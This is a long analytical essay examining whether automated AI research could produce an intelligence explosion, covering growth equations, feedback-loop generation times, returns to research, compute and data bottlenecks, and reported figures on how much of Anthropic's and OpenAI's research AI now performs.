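Moravec soon decided that he had been too optimistic about knowledge, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions, but the asymptote remained until he made speed proportional to knowledge, as Kurzweil had in his 2001 equations.

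In 2003 the two men discussed the problem with Vinge in an exchange published as *Singularity math trialogue*. According to Ord, Kurzweil thought the following equation more plausible than one with an exponent above 1:

dA/dt = A · log A

Let B be the natural logarithm of A. The equation makes the proportional growth rate of A equal to B, so B grows at a rate equal to its own value, which is exponential growth. Since A is the exponential of B, A grows double exponentially. Each doubling of A takes less time than the last, but the times don't shrink fast enough to produce an asymptote. Starting from A = 2, the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, and the total time grows without limit because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … eventually exceeds any number.

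Kurzweil repeated his reasons in his 2005 appendix, but computer prices since 2001 have not followed a double exponential. The double exponential also depends on the exact form of the model. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the asymptote back, because the doubling times then shrink roughly as 1/n² and add up to a finite number.

Ord thought of the same equation before he learned of the exchange. It would apply if A were the number of artificial researchers and each one's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. He admits that duplicated work or harder problems could easily move growth outside this narrow range.

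Kurzweil's curve has no asymptote, which also makes his singularity hard to date. The writer Kevin Kelly objected that an exponential has no special point, so a singularity will always seem near. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed about the mathematics. He replied that his metaphor is the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but high enough to make it hard to see past. His example was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet. Hardly anyone noticed when it grew from 10,000 to 20,000 computers, but the same doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed the world. This is a good reason to expect a smooth curve to have sudden effects, but it also means that the date 2045 depends on what level of computing Kurzweil considers transformative, since the shape of his curve does not determine that level.

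### The time round the loop

All these equations treat feedback as continuous, with each improvement immediately speeding up work on the next, but real feedback takes time. Sound from a loudspeaker takes about a tenth of a second to reach a microphone 30 metres away, so even the howl of audio feedback builds up in steps. Ord calls this delay the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

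World population shows why the distinction matters. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) reports that a hyperbolic curve fits the population from 1700 to 2000 well, with an asymptote in 2030, close to the 2026 date in the 1960 model that Thorstad cites. On such a curve, each doubling takes half the remaining time. Ten years before the asymptote, the population would have to double in five years. One year before, it would have to double in six months, which is less time than a pregnancy takes. The curve was therefore bound to fail before the asymptote, even with unlimited food and land, and it failed much sooner because birth rates fell.

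To allow for generation time, Ord replaces the smooth equation with one that advances a loop at a time. Take p = 2, with k and the starting value of A both equal to 1. The smooth equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each loop takes one unit and adds A² to A, the values are instead

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

This is double exponential growth, and it stays finite at any given date. Larger gains per loop would not change that, because if every loop takes the same time, only finitely many can finish by then, and a finite number of finite gains has a finite sum.

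An asymptote therefore requires the loops to get shorter. Ord proves that, if T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the lengths of successive loops, A has a vertical asymptote exactly when both of these conditions hold:

1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
2. A eventually passes every finite level.

A passes every finite level within a finite time if the durations of the loops have a finite sum and A has no ceiling. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many loops finish by any given date, so A is still finite then. A ceiling would keep A finite even after infinitely many loops.

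Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the first loop takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. A company would complete about 12,000 loops in the first ten years, but the total time for all the loops is infinite, so there is no asymptote even if every loop multiplies A by an enormous factor. If the loops shorten slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 years instead of 1/n, they all fit into about 101 years, and A reaches infinity even if the nth loop adds only 1/n to it. The asymptote therefore depends much more on how quickly the loops shorten than on how much each one improves A.

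### A floor under the loop

Both conditions hold for Solomonoff's machines that design their own faster computers, with doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on. His original model is more gradual, because the artificial researchers have to be bought. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that a larger research community makes computers cheaper faster, and that cheaper computers let the same budget enlarge the community. He calculated that the "infinity point" would come in less than five years if a year's budget could buy the equivalent of all human computer scientists at the starting price. With a tenth of that budget it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth more than 21. He regarded the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and for the 11-year case he predicted growth of at least a hundredfold.

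A simple way to make the equations fail is to set a minimum time for each doubling, such as one month. The first five doublings still take 46½ months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but now takes a month, as does every later one. Computer speed then grows 4,096-fold a year, which is very fast but finite. The table shows speed as a multiple of its starting value for several minimum times.

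| Minimum time per doubling | After 4 years | After 5 years | After 6 years | Eventual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | no value | no value | none defined |
| 1 month | 64 | 262,144 | about 1.1 billion | 4,096-fold |
| 3 months | 32 | 512 | 8,192 | 16-fold |
| 1 year | 8 | 16 | 32 | 2-fold |

After three years, all four versions are at exactly 4. Someone who had only measured computer speed up to then could not tell which row described the world. They would also need to know how short the loop can get.

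In this example each loop brings one doubling. If the gain per loop kept growing instead, the doubling time could shrink towards zero while the loop stayed a month long. Growth would keep accelerating but would still have no vertical asymptote.

### Fast loops and slow loops

The loops in AI development take anywhere from seconds to decades to complete. The fastest involve agent software, since an agent can quickly redesign its own scaffold, the ordinary program that gives the model its instructions and runs its tools. But the model itself stays the same, so Ord expects the gains from this loop alone to run out soon.

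According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), training a leading model from scratch takes about three months, and fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but at recent rates of growth it would take about a year to print as many AI chips as already exist. Building new chip factories takes longer still, and Ord thinks developing a successor to the light-based technique that prints today's most advanced chips could take decades.

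Davidson and colleagues expect companies to use the fastest sources of improvement first and turn to slower ones as the fast ones run out. Generation time might then get longer during an explosion, whereas a vertical asymptote requires it to get shorter. AI could also shorten the slow loops, for example by finding quicker ways to build factories, so it is uncertain whether generation time would rise or fall overall.

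How quickly AI progress can accelerate depends heavily on how far companies can shorten training. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies fast AI progress, argues that retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent it. It estimates that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. A company could use a sixth doubling to train an equally good model in half the time. Progress would still accelerate, but each doubling of its pace would take six efficiency doublings instead of five.

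The argument works as long as training can keep getting shorter. After ten such rounds, a training run that began at 90 days would last about two hours. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies cannot split the work among enough chips. Ord expects training time to reach some limit. The two positions are compatible for the first few rounds, when a run shrinks from three months to a few weeks, and conflict only later. In the note's simple models, an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if the first run takes about three months, even if later runs get shorter. Improvements that need no retraining could speed it up.

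A larger workforce would not remove the limit either. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number R, like the one for an epidemic. It compares how much an improvement helps later research with how quickly that research gets harder. If R is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade. More researchers make them grow faster, but the growth rate cannot exceed

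ln(R) / τ

where τ is the length of a cycle. With R = 2 and a three-month cycle, the effects can at most double every three months. The 20 million artificial researchers that Chan and colleagues imagine could not raise this limit just by working harder. They would have to shorten the cycle or make each improvement more useful to the next.

In Burtsev's model, rapid progress is also poor evidence that a loop has taken off. A company with a huge budget can improve its models quickly while the reproduction number R is below 1, and a loop with R just above 1 may at first look like ordinary progress. If companies learn enough from one another's improvements, R can be above 1 for the industry as a whole even when it isn't for any single company.

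### Four phases and a ceiling

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely, and that a system might then improve by a constant factor in each loop. An explosion would go through these phases:

- **Phase 0:** People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI takes over more of the work and the loops get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
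- **Phase 2:** The loops cannot get any shorter, and growth is exponential again, now at a machine pace.
- **Phase 3:** The system runs out of room for improvement, and growth levels off.

Only phase 1 is faster than exponential, and a hyperbola could fit part of it well. The growth rate in Kurzweil's double exponential keeps rising until computation reaches its physical limits, whereas the growth rate in Ord's curve stops rising much earlier, when the loop reaches its minimum time.

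The ceiling in phase 3 could be lower than the highest intelligence that physics allows. Growth might stop at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks. It might also stop because the training data lacks information that nobody has written down. Two explosions that start from different systems could therefore end at very different levels.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could multiply the effective computing power of AI by about ten trillion, or about 43 doublings, before it hits physical limits. Those doublings would take a little over three and a half years at one a month, or almost eleven years at one every three months. The estimate is very rough, but an error of a factor of a thousand would change the shorter time by only about ten months, since it amounts to about ten doublings.

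Growth without an asymptote can still be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster without otherwise changing the growth curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

The phases would also be hard to recognise while they were happening. Suppose some measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues for a year, the measure rises about 310-fold. A growth rate that rises by the same amount every month never produces an asymptote, but someone using the equation with the exponent p would conclude that p is above 1 and that an asymptote is coming. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can be evidence for or against an asymptote, but cannot establish whether one lies ahead.

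### No agreed scale for intelligence

The equations also assume that A can be measured as a number, but researchers don't agree on what to measure. Chollet, for example, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a system with many skills could score lower than one that learns more efficiently. Even if researchers agreed on how to rank every AI system, they would have to decide how far apart the systems are.

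The choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. If a quantity A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, as with the Elo ratings of chess programs. A vertical asymptote depends less on the scale, because if A goes to infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too. Forecasters can therefore disagree about whether progress is exponential and still agree about whether it is heading for an asymptote.

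The agreement no longer holds when one of the scales has a maximum. For example, the testing organisation METR tracks the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of work. If its time horizon is 10 hours, it completes 93.3% of one-hour tasks. At 100 hours it completes 99.3%, and at 1,000 hours 99.93%. If the horizon became infinite, the success rate would only reach its maximum of 100%.

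Physicists faced a similar problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that its source was his choice of coordinates, not a physical infinity.

An agent with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's test. It might still be bad at learning from a few examples, remembering what it learned on the job, or having original ideas. Another system might do the same work with far less computing power, or solve much harder problems. The present test could not detect an infinite horizon, because its longest tasks take a person about 16 hours. An infinite horizon also would not shorten the feedback loop much, because the horizon measures how long an agent can work without failing, not how fast it works.

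Efficiency has a similar weakness. Ord writes that even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might not produce a system that does well at work with no clear way to score the results.

Generation time is easier to measure because time has standard units. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for the later training in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

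## Whether diminishing returns or scarce compute would stop the loop

A feedback loop speeds up AI research only if the researchers it adds outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The usual evidence for that difficulty is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The paper compares research effort with results in fields such as farming, drug development and computer hardware, and finds that the same rate of progress took more and more research. Its best-known case is Moore's law, where research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. Thorstad cites this rise as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

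The figure also shows how well the research paid. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or some 21 times over the whole period. An 18-fold increase in effort is only about four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistors. If research effort had grown in proportion to the chips, as it might have if the chips had done the research themselves, progress would have accelerated sharply. Instead it kept a steady pace, because the effort came from people and money, which grew much more slowly. (Bloom and his colleagues measured effort by spending, so the ratio of five credits researchers and their equipment together.)

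### When returns are high enough

Jones had published a general equation for this race in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

A is the efficiency of the software, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponents are the ones in Ord's formula: λ for how much extra researchers add, and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a λ of 0.75, for example, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.7 times as fast. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

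(dA/dt) / A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

With a β of 0.5 and a team of fixed size, the growth rate halves by the time efficiency has quadrupled, so the company has to keep hiring to hold the rate steady. Software seems to behave this way too. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), historical studies by Ege Erdil and colleagues and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found that past software progress does not sustain its own acceleration without further feedback.

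Automation supplies that further feedback. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C, the number of researchers grows in proportion to the efficiency of the software:

L = C · A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

and the growth rate becomes

(dA/dt) / A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if this rate rises as A rises, which happens exactly when λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write the condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

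r = λ / β > 1

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. So the figure of about five for Moore's law is a rough estimate of r for computer hardware.

Take a β of 0.5, and let the first doubling of efficiency take four months. If λ is 0.75, then r is 1.5 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.25. Each doubling takes about 0.84 times as long as the one before, so all of them together take

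4 / (1 − 0.84) = 25 months

The formula's asymptote falls on that date, but a real company would not reach it because each generation would take some minimum time. If λ is 0.35, then r is 0.7 and each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long as the last.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.1 months | 4 months | 2 months |
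| Tenth doubling | 10.2 months | 4 months | 0.8 months |
| First ten doublings together | 67 months | 40 months | 21 months |
| All doublings | never complete | never complete | 25 months |

Even in the slowest case, software becomes about a thousand times more efficient in five and a half years. Progress can therefore be rapid when r is below 1, although it cannot keep accelerating. In this model, a one-time purchase of more chips shortens every doubling but does not change r.

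### Estimates for AI software

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research, counting the people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The central estimates are all above 1, which favours acceleration, but two of the intervals extend below 1, so the data don't rule out deceleration.

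Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate their tenfold speedup within a year and a half of full automation. They averaged the three subfields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and started from a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last, so after nine doublings, or 17 months, growth is more than ten times as fast.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since Ord describes λ as at most 1. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. With r unchanged, the tenfold speedup takes 17 months at a λ of 1.40, about 23 months at 1, and about 44 months at 0.5. Two companies with the same r could therefore accelerate at very different speeds if their λ differed.

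The high λ may mean that the estimates credit researchers with progress that came partly from chips. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some methods show their full value only in large models. The transformer, for instance, brings much larger gains when a company has a lot of computing power for training than when it has little. In a software-driven explosion the stock of chips would hardly grow, so r would be lower than the historical figure. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

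Chan and colleagues also list reasons why r could be higher. Most estimates leave out better tools for agents and improvements made after the first stage of training. They also count artificial researchers without measuring their talent, though perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius. Chan and colleagues don't know whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. They also point out that economists have mostly tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year.

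A cruder check is to divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, using figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training in small models, to tenfold for the whole process.

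| Growth of efficiency per year | r if research effort doubles each year | r if it grows 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 1.9 |

These values fall on both sides of 1. They describe researchers and chips growing together, so they do not show what researchers could achieve if the chips stayed the same.

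The published estimates are also less independent than they look. Whitfill co-wrote both the estimate of r and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Davidson co-wrote the historical study with Eth, is one of Chan's co-authors, and has long worked with Forethought. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would be enough to sustain acceleration. This estimate is a judgement about the same thin evidence, and it leaves out any efforts to slow AI down.

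### Software and hardware together

Loops that are too weak to keep accelerating on their own can do so together. Suppose a 1% improvement in software makes software research 0.6% faster and hardware research 0.5% faster, while a 1% improvement in hardware makes hardware research 0.6% faster and software research 0.5% faster. Neither loop could keep accelerating alone, because a 1% improvement speeds up research in the same field by only 0.6%. But if both software and hardware improve by 1%, research in each becomes 1.1% faster, and growth accelerates.

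Davidson and three co-authors derived the general condition for such networks in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* makes a similar argument and puts the threshold for explosive growth surprisingly low, at 13% of tasks automated. High returns in hardware help explain how the threshold could be so low. If AI supplies a share s of research effort, a loop in this kind of model sustains itself when r · s is above 1. With an r of 5, as in Moore's law, any share above 20% is enough, and other loops could lower that figure further.

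The 13% figure depends on a generous assumption about the tasks that people still do. In the model behind it, output is the product of human and machine work, each raised to a power equal to its share of tasks. A thousandfold increase in machine work then raises output by a factor of 1,000^0.13, or about 2.5, and output has no ceiling as machine work grows. But if the project can't be completed until people finish their 87% of the work, even free and instantaneous machine work makes it only 1.15 times as fast.

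The World Commerce Review article acknowledges that the threshold depends on this assumption, and expects human bottlenecks to be important in practice. As AI labour becomes abundant, each extra unit adds less, and growth trails off. In the model, automating new tasks quickly enough can offset this and sustain growth. The argument therefore depends less on reaching 13% than on how fast automation continues afterwards.

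### Why the same model gives opposite impressions

The calculations so far assume that AI does all the research or a fixed share of it. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how strong the loop is today, while people and agents work together. In their model, acceleration sustains itself without any growth in staff or chips if

r · e · c > 1

Here c is the percentage by which AI capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%, and e is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. The product e · c is the share of an efficiency gain that comes back as extra research effort. Under full automation with L = C · A, that share is 100%, so the condition is again that r exceeds 1.

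One estimate of the loop's strength uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By this estimate, the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents became available, or about 60% of what the loop needs. The estimated gain has been growing recently.

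Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reached a figure much less favorable to an explosion. He also used a model from the Elasticity Institute, with which Cunningham and all the paper's co-authors are affiliated, but concluded that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself", which puts it at 10 to 20% of the necessary strength.

If r is 1.4, close to the average Chan and colleagues used, the three positions imply very different returns from a gain in efficiency.

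| | Share of an efficiency gain that returns as research effort | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, after full automation | 100% | 1.4 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, today | 43% | 0.6 |
| Naam, today | 7–14% | 0.1–0.2 |

Holding r fixed is a simplification, since Naam also emphasises that progress gets harder. But the comparison shows that much of the disagreement is about automation rather than the difficulty of ideas. Someone could accept Naam's figure for today's loop and still expect an explosion if agents later take over the whole research process and nothing else holds it back.

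The gap between Naam and Cunningham's group is narrower, and seems to depend on how much more research the companies get from better AI. If Naam used the same 15% threshold, his result would mean that one more point on the index makes research only 1.5 to 3% more productive. He argues that impressive figures about AI lead to much smaller gains in real research, and he takes OpenAI's own data as evidence that the loop is weak. Cunningham and colleagues rely on reports of how much faster engineers work. An engineer who writes code twice as fast does not necessarily discover twice as many improvements, so their 9% could easily be too high.

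The difference matters even if the loop never sustains itself. An improvement that returns 60% of itself also brings 60% of that 60%, and so on, as in Chalmers's shrinking series. If a loop has strength s, and staff and chips keep growing as before, the long-run growth rate is multiplied by

1 / (1 − s)

Cunningham's central figure, a strength of 0.6, would make growth 2.5 times as fast if it held for long enough, which is a large speedup but not an explosion. Naam's range would make growth only 11 to 25% faster.

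Neither side is very confident. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They could not find overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks they examined, so they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam writes that he could be wrong too, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Noah Smith, who published Naam's post on his blog, calls himself agnostic because the case rests on many assumptions.

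### Chips for experiments

More artificial researchers may not produce proportionally more research, although the step from today's loop to a fully automated one assumes they will. They also need computing power for their experiments, and a software-driven explosion would have to run on roughly the chips that already exist. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute on the final training of models it released and the other 90% on experiments.

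Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models, according to an older estimate. If a company divides its budget sensibly between people and chips, 10% more researchers with the same chips should increase total research effort by only about 3%. If the gain were larger, the company would already have moved money from chips to salaries. With an r of 1.4 and a share of one third, the strength of a fully automated loop is less than 0.5. The assumption that L = C · A would then be far too generous.

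That calculation would be too pessimistic, however, if researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily they can, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used a standard formula in which research effort R depends on researchers L and experimental compute E. With equal weights, it is

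R = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ = 1 − 1/σ, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The table shows how much research effort would grow if a company had a thousand times as many researchers and no more chips. The values of σ are illustrations, not Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
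| 2 | 266-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |

If σ is 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could at most double the research effort, so the feedback loop would fade no matter how good they were at saving labour. There is no such limit if σ is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the baseline version, researchers and computing power are substitutes, so a large artificial workforce could make up for scarce chips. In the other, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the two inputs are complements, and a software-driven explosion looks impossible.

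To see why this assumption matters, suppose a company's stock of chips and its largest training run both grow tenfold. The company can run ten times as many small experiments, but no more at full scale. Better software does not solve the problem, because a method that halves the compute an experiment needs also lets the company train a better model with its existing chips. Testing ideas on that model takes as large a share of the chips as before.

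So it matters a great deal whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. They have done so for some purposes since at least 2020, when researchers showed that performance follows regular curves as models grow. A company can train several small models, fit a curve and predict how a larger one will perform. But a method's advantage can change with model size. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about eightfold and nearly a hundredfold, so someone who tested only small models would have missed most of the benefit.

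Agents could reduce the need for experiments if they learn to choose them better. In some situations, AI systems already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. Agents might also find better ways to extrapolate from small models, or turn to methods that need fewer experiments. But a good forecast is only useful if the company trusts it enough to skip the test, and mistakes in a full-scale training run waste months.

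Companies can also buy more chips with the money they earn from better AI. Cunningham and colleagues add this route to their model, in which the strengths of the loops add up. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, the economic loops would have to supply more than 0.4 to bring the total above 1. The economic route already operates on a small scale, since each company's revenue helps pay for its next data centre. But it takes longer than improving software, and shortages of electricity or capital could slow it down. Outsiders would also have a better chance of seeing an explosion coming if it depended on buying chips than if software alone drove it.

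### Data and work that agents cannot do

Human text could become a bottleneck before chips do. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a scenario in which agents automate AI research and, within a few months, generate the data and practice tasks for their successors. Sceptics think this scenario glosses over problems that would slow the process considerably.

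The severity of the data shortage depends partly on whether better algorithms let a model learn more from each page. If they do, algorithmic progress has the same effect as adding data. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that most past progress was of this kind, so AI research alone could relieve the shortage. But an algorithm cannot extract information that a text does not contain, so knowledge that doctors or managers have never written down would still have to come from another source.

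An explosion could therefore happen in some abilities and not others. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help with AI research from those useful in the rest of the economy. Only the research abilities have to improve for the loop to continue. Agents could become extremely good at making training cheaper while their medical or commercial judgement improved slowly for lack of data. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) likewise argues that automating AI research is not enough for superintelligence, though he warns that some of his claims are "bombastic". His title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

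Even within AI research, agents will be better at some jobs than others. They can check within minutes whether a model runs faster, but may need a long and expensive experiment to tell whether a new network design is better. Cunningham and colleagues show how such differences could produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose a training process has two parts, and total efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the parts like this:

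1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If a process has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and agents make one of them ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even making that part infinitely efficient would no more than double the efficiency of the whole. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already runs at half a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

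Human review can weaken the loop in a similar way. Burtsev separates the gain that better AI could bring to research from the fraction that survives testing, review and training to reach the next system. If a company could double the effect of each improvement from one development cycle to the next, but only 40% of the gain gets through, the reproduction number falls from 2 to 0.8 and the effects fade. The company might then strengthen the loop more by hiring reviewers or building better tests than by making its agents more capable.

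In Burtsev's model, the same loop can also pass the threshold and later fall below it. As a research programme approaches the limit of its methods, further improvements get harder without bound, so the reproduction number falls towards zero. A new kind of architecture could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration. This resembles Kurzweil's chain of paradigms, but the model does not guarantee that a new paradigm will arrive in time.

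Training time limits an intelligence explosion by delaying when each improvement can contribute to the next, rather than by making the improvements smaller. Some experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones, so even a million extra agents would have to wait for those results.

### Measurements that would decide it

Cunningham and colleagues think the strength of the loop may be the most important quantity to estimate and track. They list figures that companies could publish without revealing their methods, including how fast software efficiency is growing, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how companies split research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. They found no data on how much companies spend running AI systems to do research.

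Published figures alone would still not fully separate the effects of people, agents and chips, because companies tend to add all three at the same time. A company could separate them by experiment, for example by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power, or by comparing how many methods perform in small tests and at full scale.

| Disputed point | What to measure | Result that would support an explosion |
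|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Yearly growth in efficiency and in each research input | r stays above 1 after removing the contribution of extra chips |
| Compute for experiments | Discoveries by similar teams with different numbers of agents and chips | Teams with more agents but no more chips make many more discoveries |
| Small and large models | The same methods tested at several sizes | Small tests reliably pick the methods that work best in the largest models |
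| Hard-to-automate work | Share of complete research projects that agents finish, and where the others stall | The remaining human work shrinks quickly and stops causing delays |
| Data | Progress on skills without automatic scores | Skills improve without a matching increase in human examples |
| Training time | Time from an improvement to its use in the next system | Companies shorten it without losing much of the gain |

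The experiment with agents and chips would be especially useful because it bears on the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model and on the large disagreement between Naam and those who expect an explosion. A short trial would overstate r, though, because a team with ten times as many agents may make rapid progress for a month by using up easy improvements and then slow down.

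## Whether agents have sped up AI research so far

Since June 2026, AI companies have published a lot about how much of their own work they have automated. Most of it concerns code and working time, which are much easier to measure than discoveries. OpenAI concedes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the amount of code its research teams produce is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because it is uncertain how that amount relates to research progress.

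### From code to capability

People who discuss automated research often confuse four quantities: the share of code AI writes, the time AI saves each researcher, the overall speed of research, and the rate at which models become more capable. The share of code AI writes can rise greatly while that rate hardly changes.

Suppose a research project takes ten days. Writing code takes five, and choosing the question, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results take the other five. Suppose agents then write 80% of the code, and coding, including checking the agents' code, falls to 1.25 days. The project now takes 6.25 days, so each researcher completes 1.6 times as many projects.

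Research as a whole speeds up by less, because experiments also need chips. If researchers' work counts for a third of total research effort, roughly its share of past development costs, research becomes 1.6^(1/3), or 1.17, times as fast. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. If research accounts for half of the gains in capability and extra computing power for the other half, capability rises

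½ × 1 + ½ × 1.17 = 1.08

times as fast as before.

| Quantity | Change in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | From nothing to 80% |
| Projects per researcher | 1.6 times as many |
| Speed of research | 1.17 times as fast |
| Speed of capability gains | 1.08 times as fast |

The weights are illustrative, and agents may also help with the other five days, but the third row is close to a real estimate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that if AI made researchers' labour 1.6 times as productive, overall AI progress would be about 1.2 times as fast.

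### What Anthropic and OpenAI have counted

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's leaders have cited 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Some of the gain was also lost because review became a bottleneck, as people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

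Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. In an earlier staff survey, 27% of the work Claude helped with consisted of tasks nobody would otherwise have done, such as nice-to-have dashboards, and counting those at full value would exaggerate the benefit. Even with this restriction, Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

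Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same code for training a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. In another experiment, agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

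Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, and asked Claude what it would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. The researcher had made a mistake in every case, so the result does not mean that Claude has better judgement. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

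By September Anthropic had a figure that covers more of the research process. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Even if that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast.

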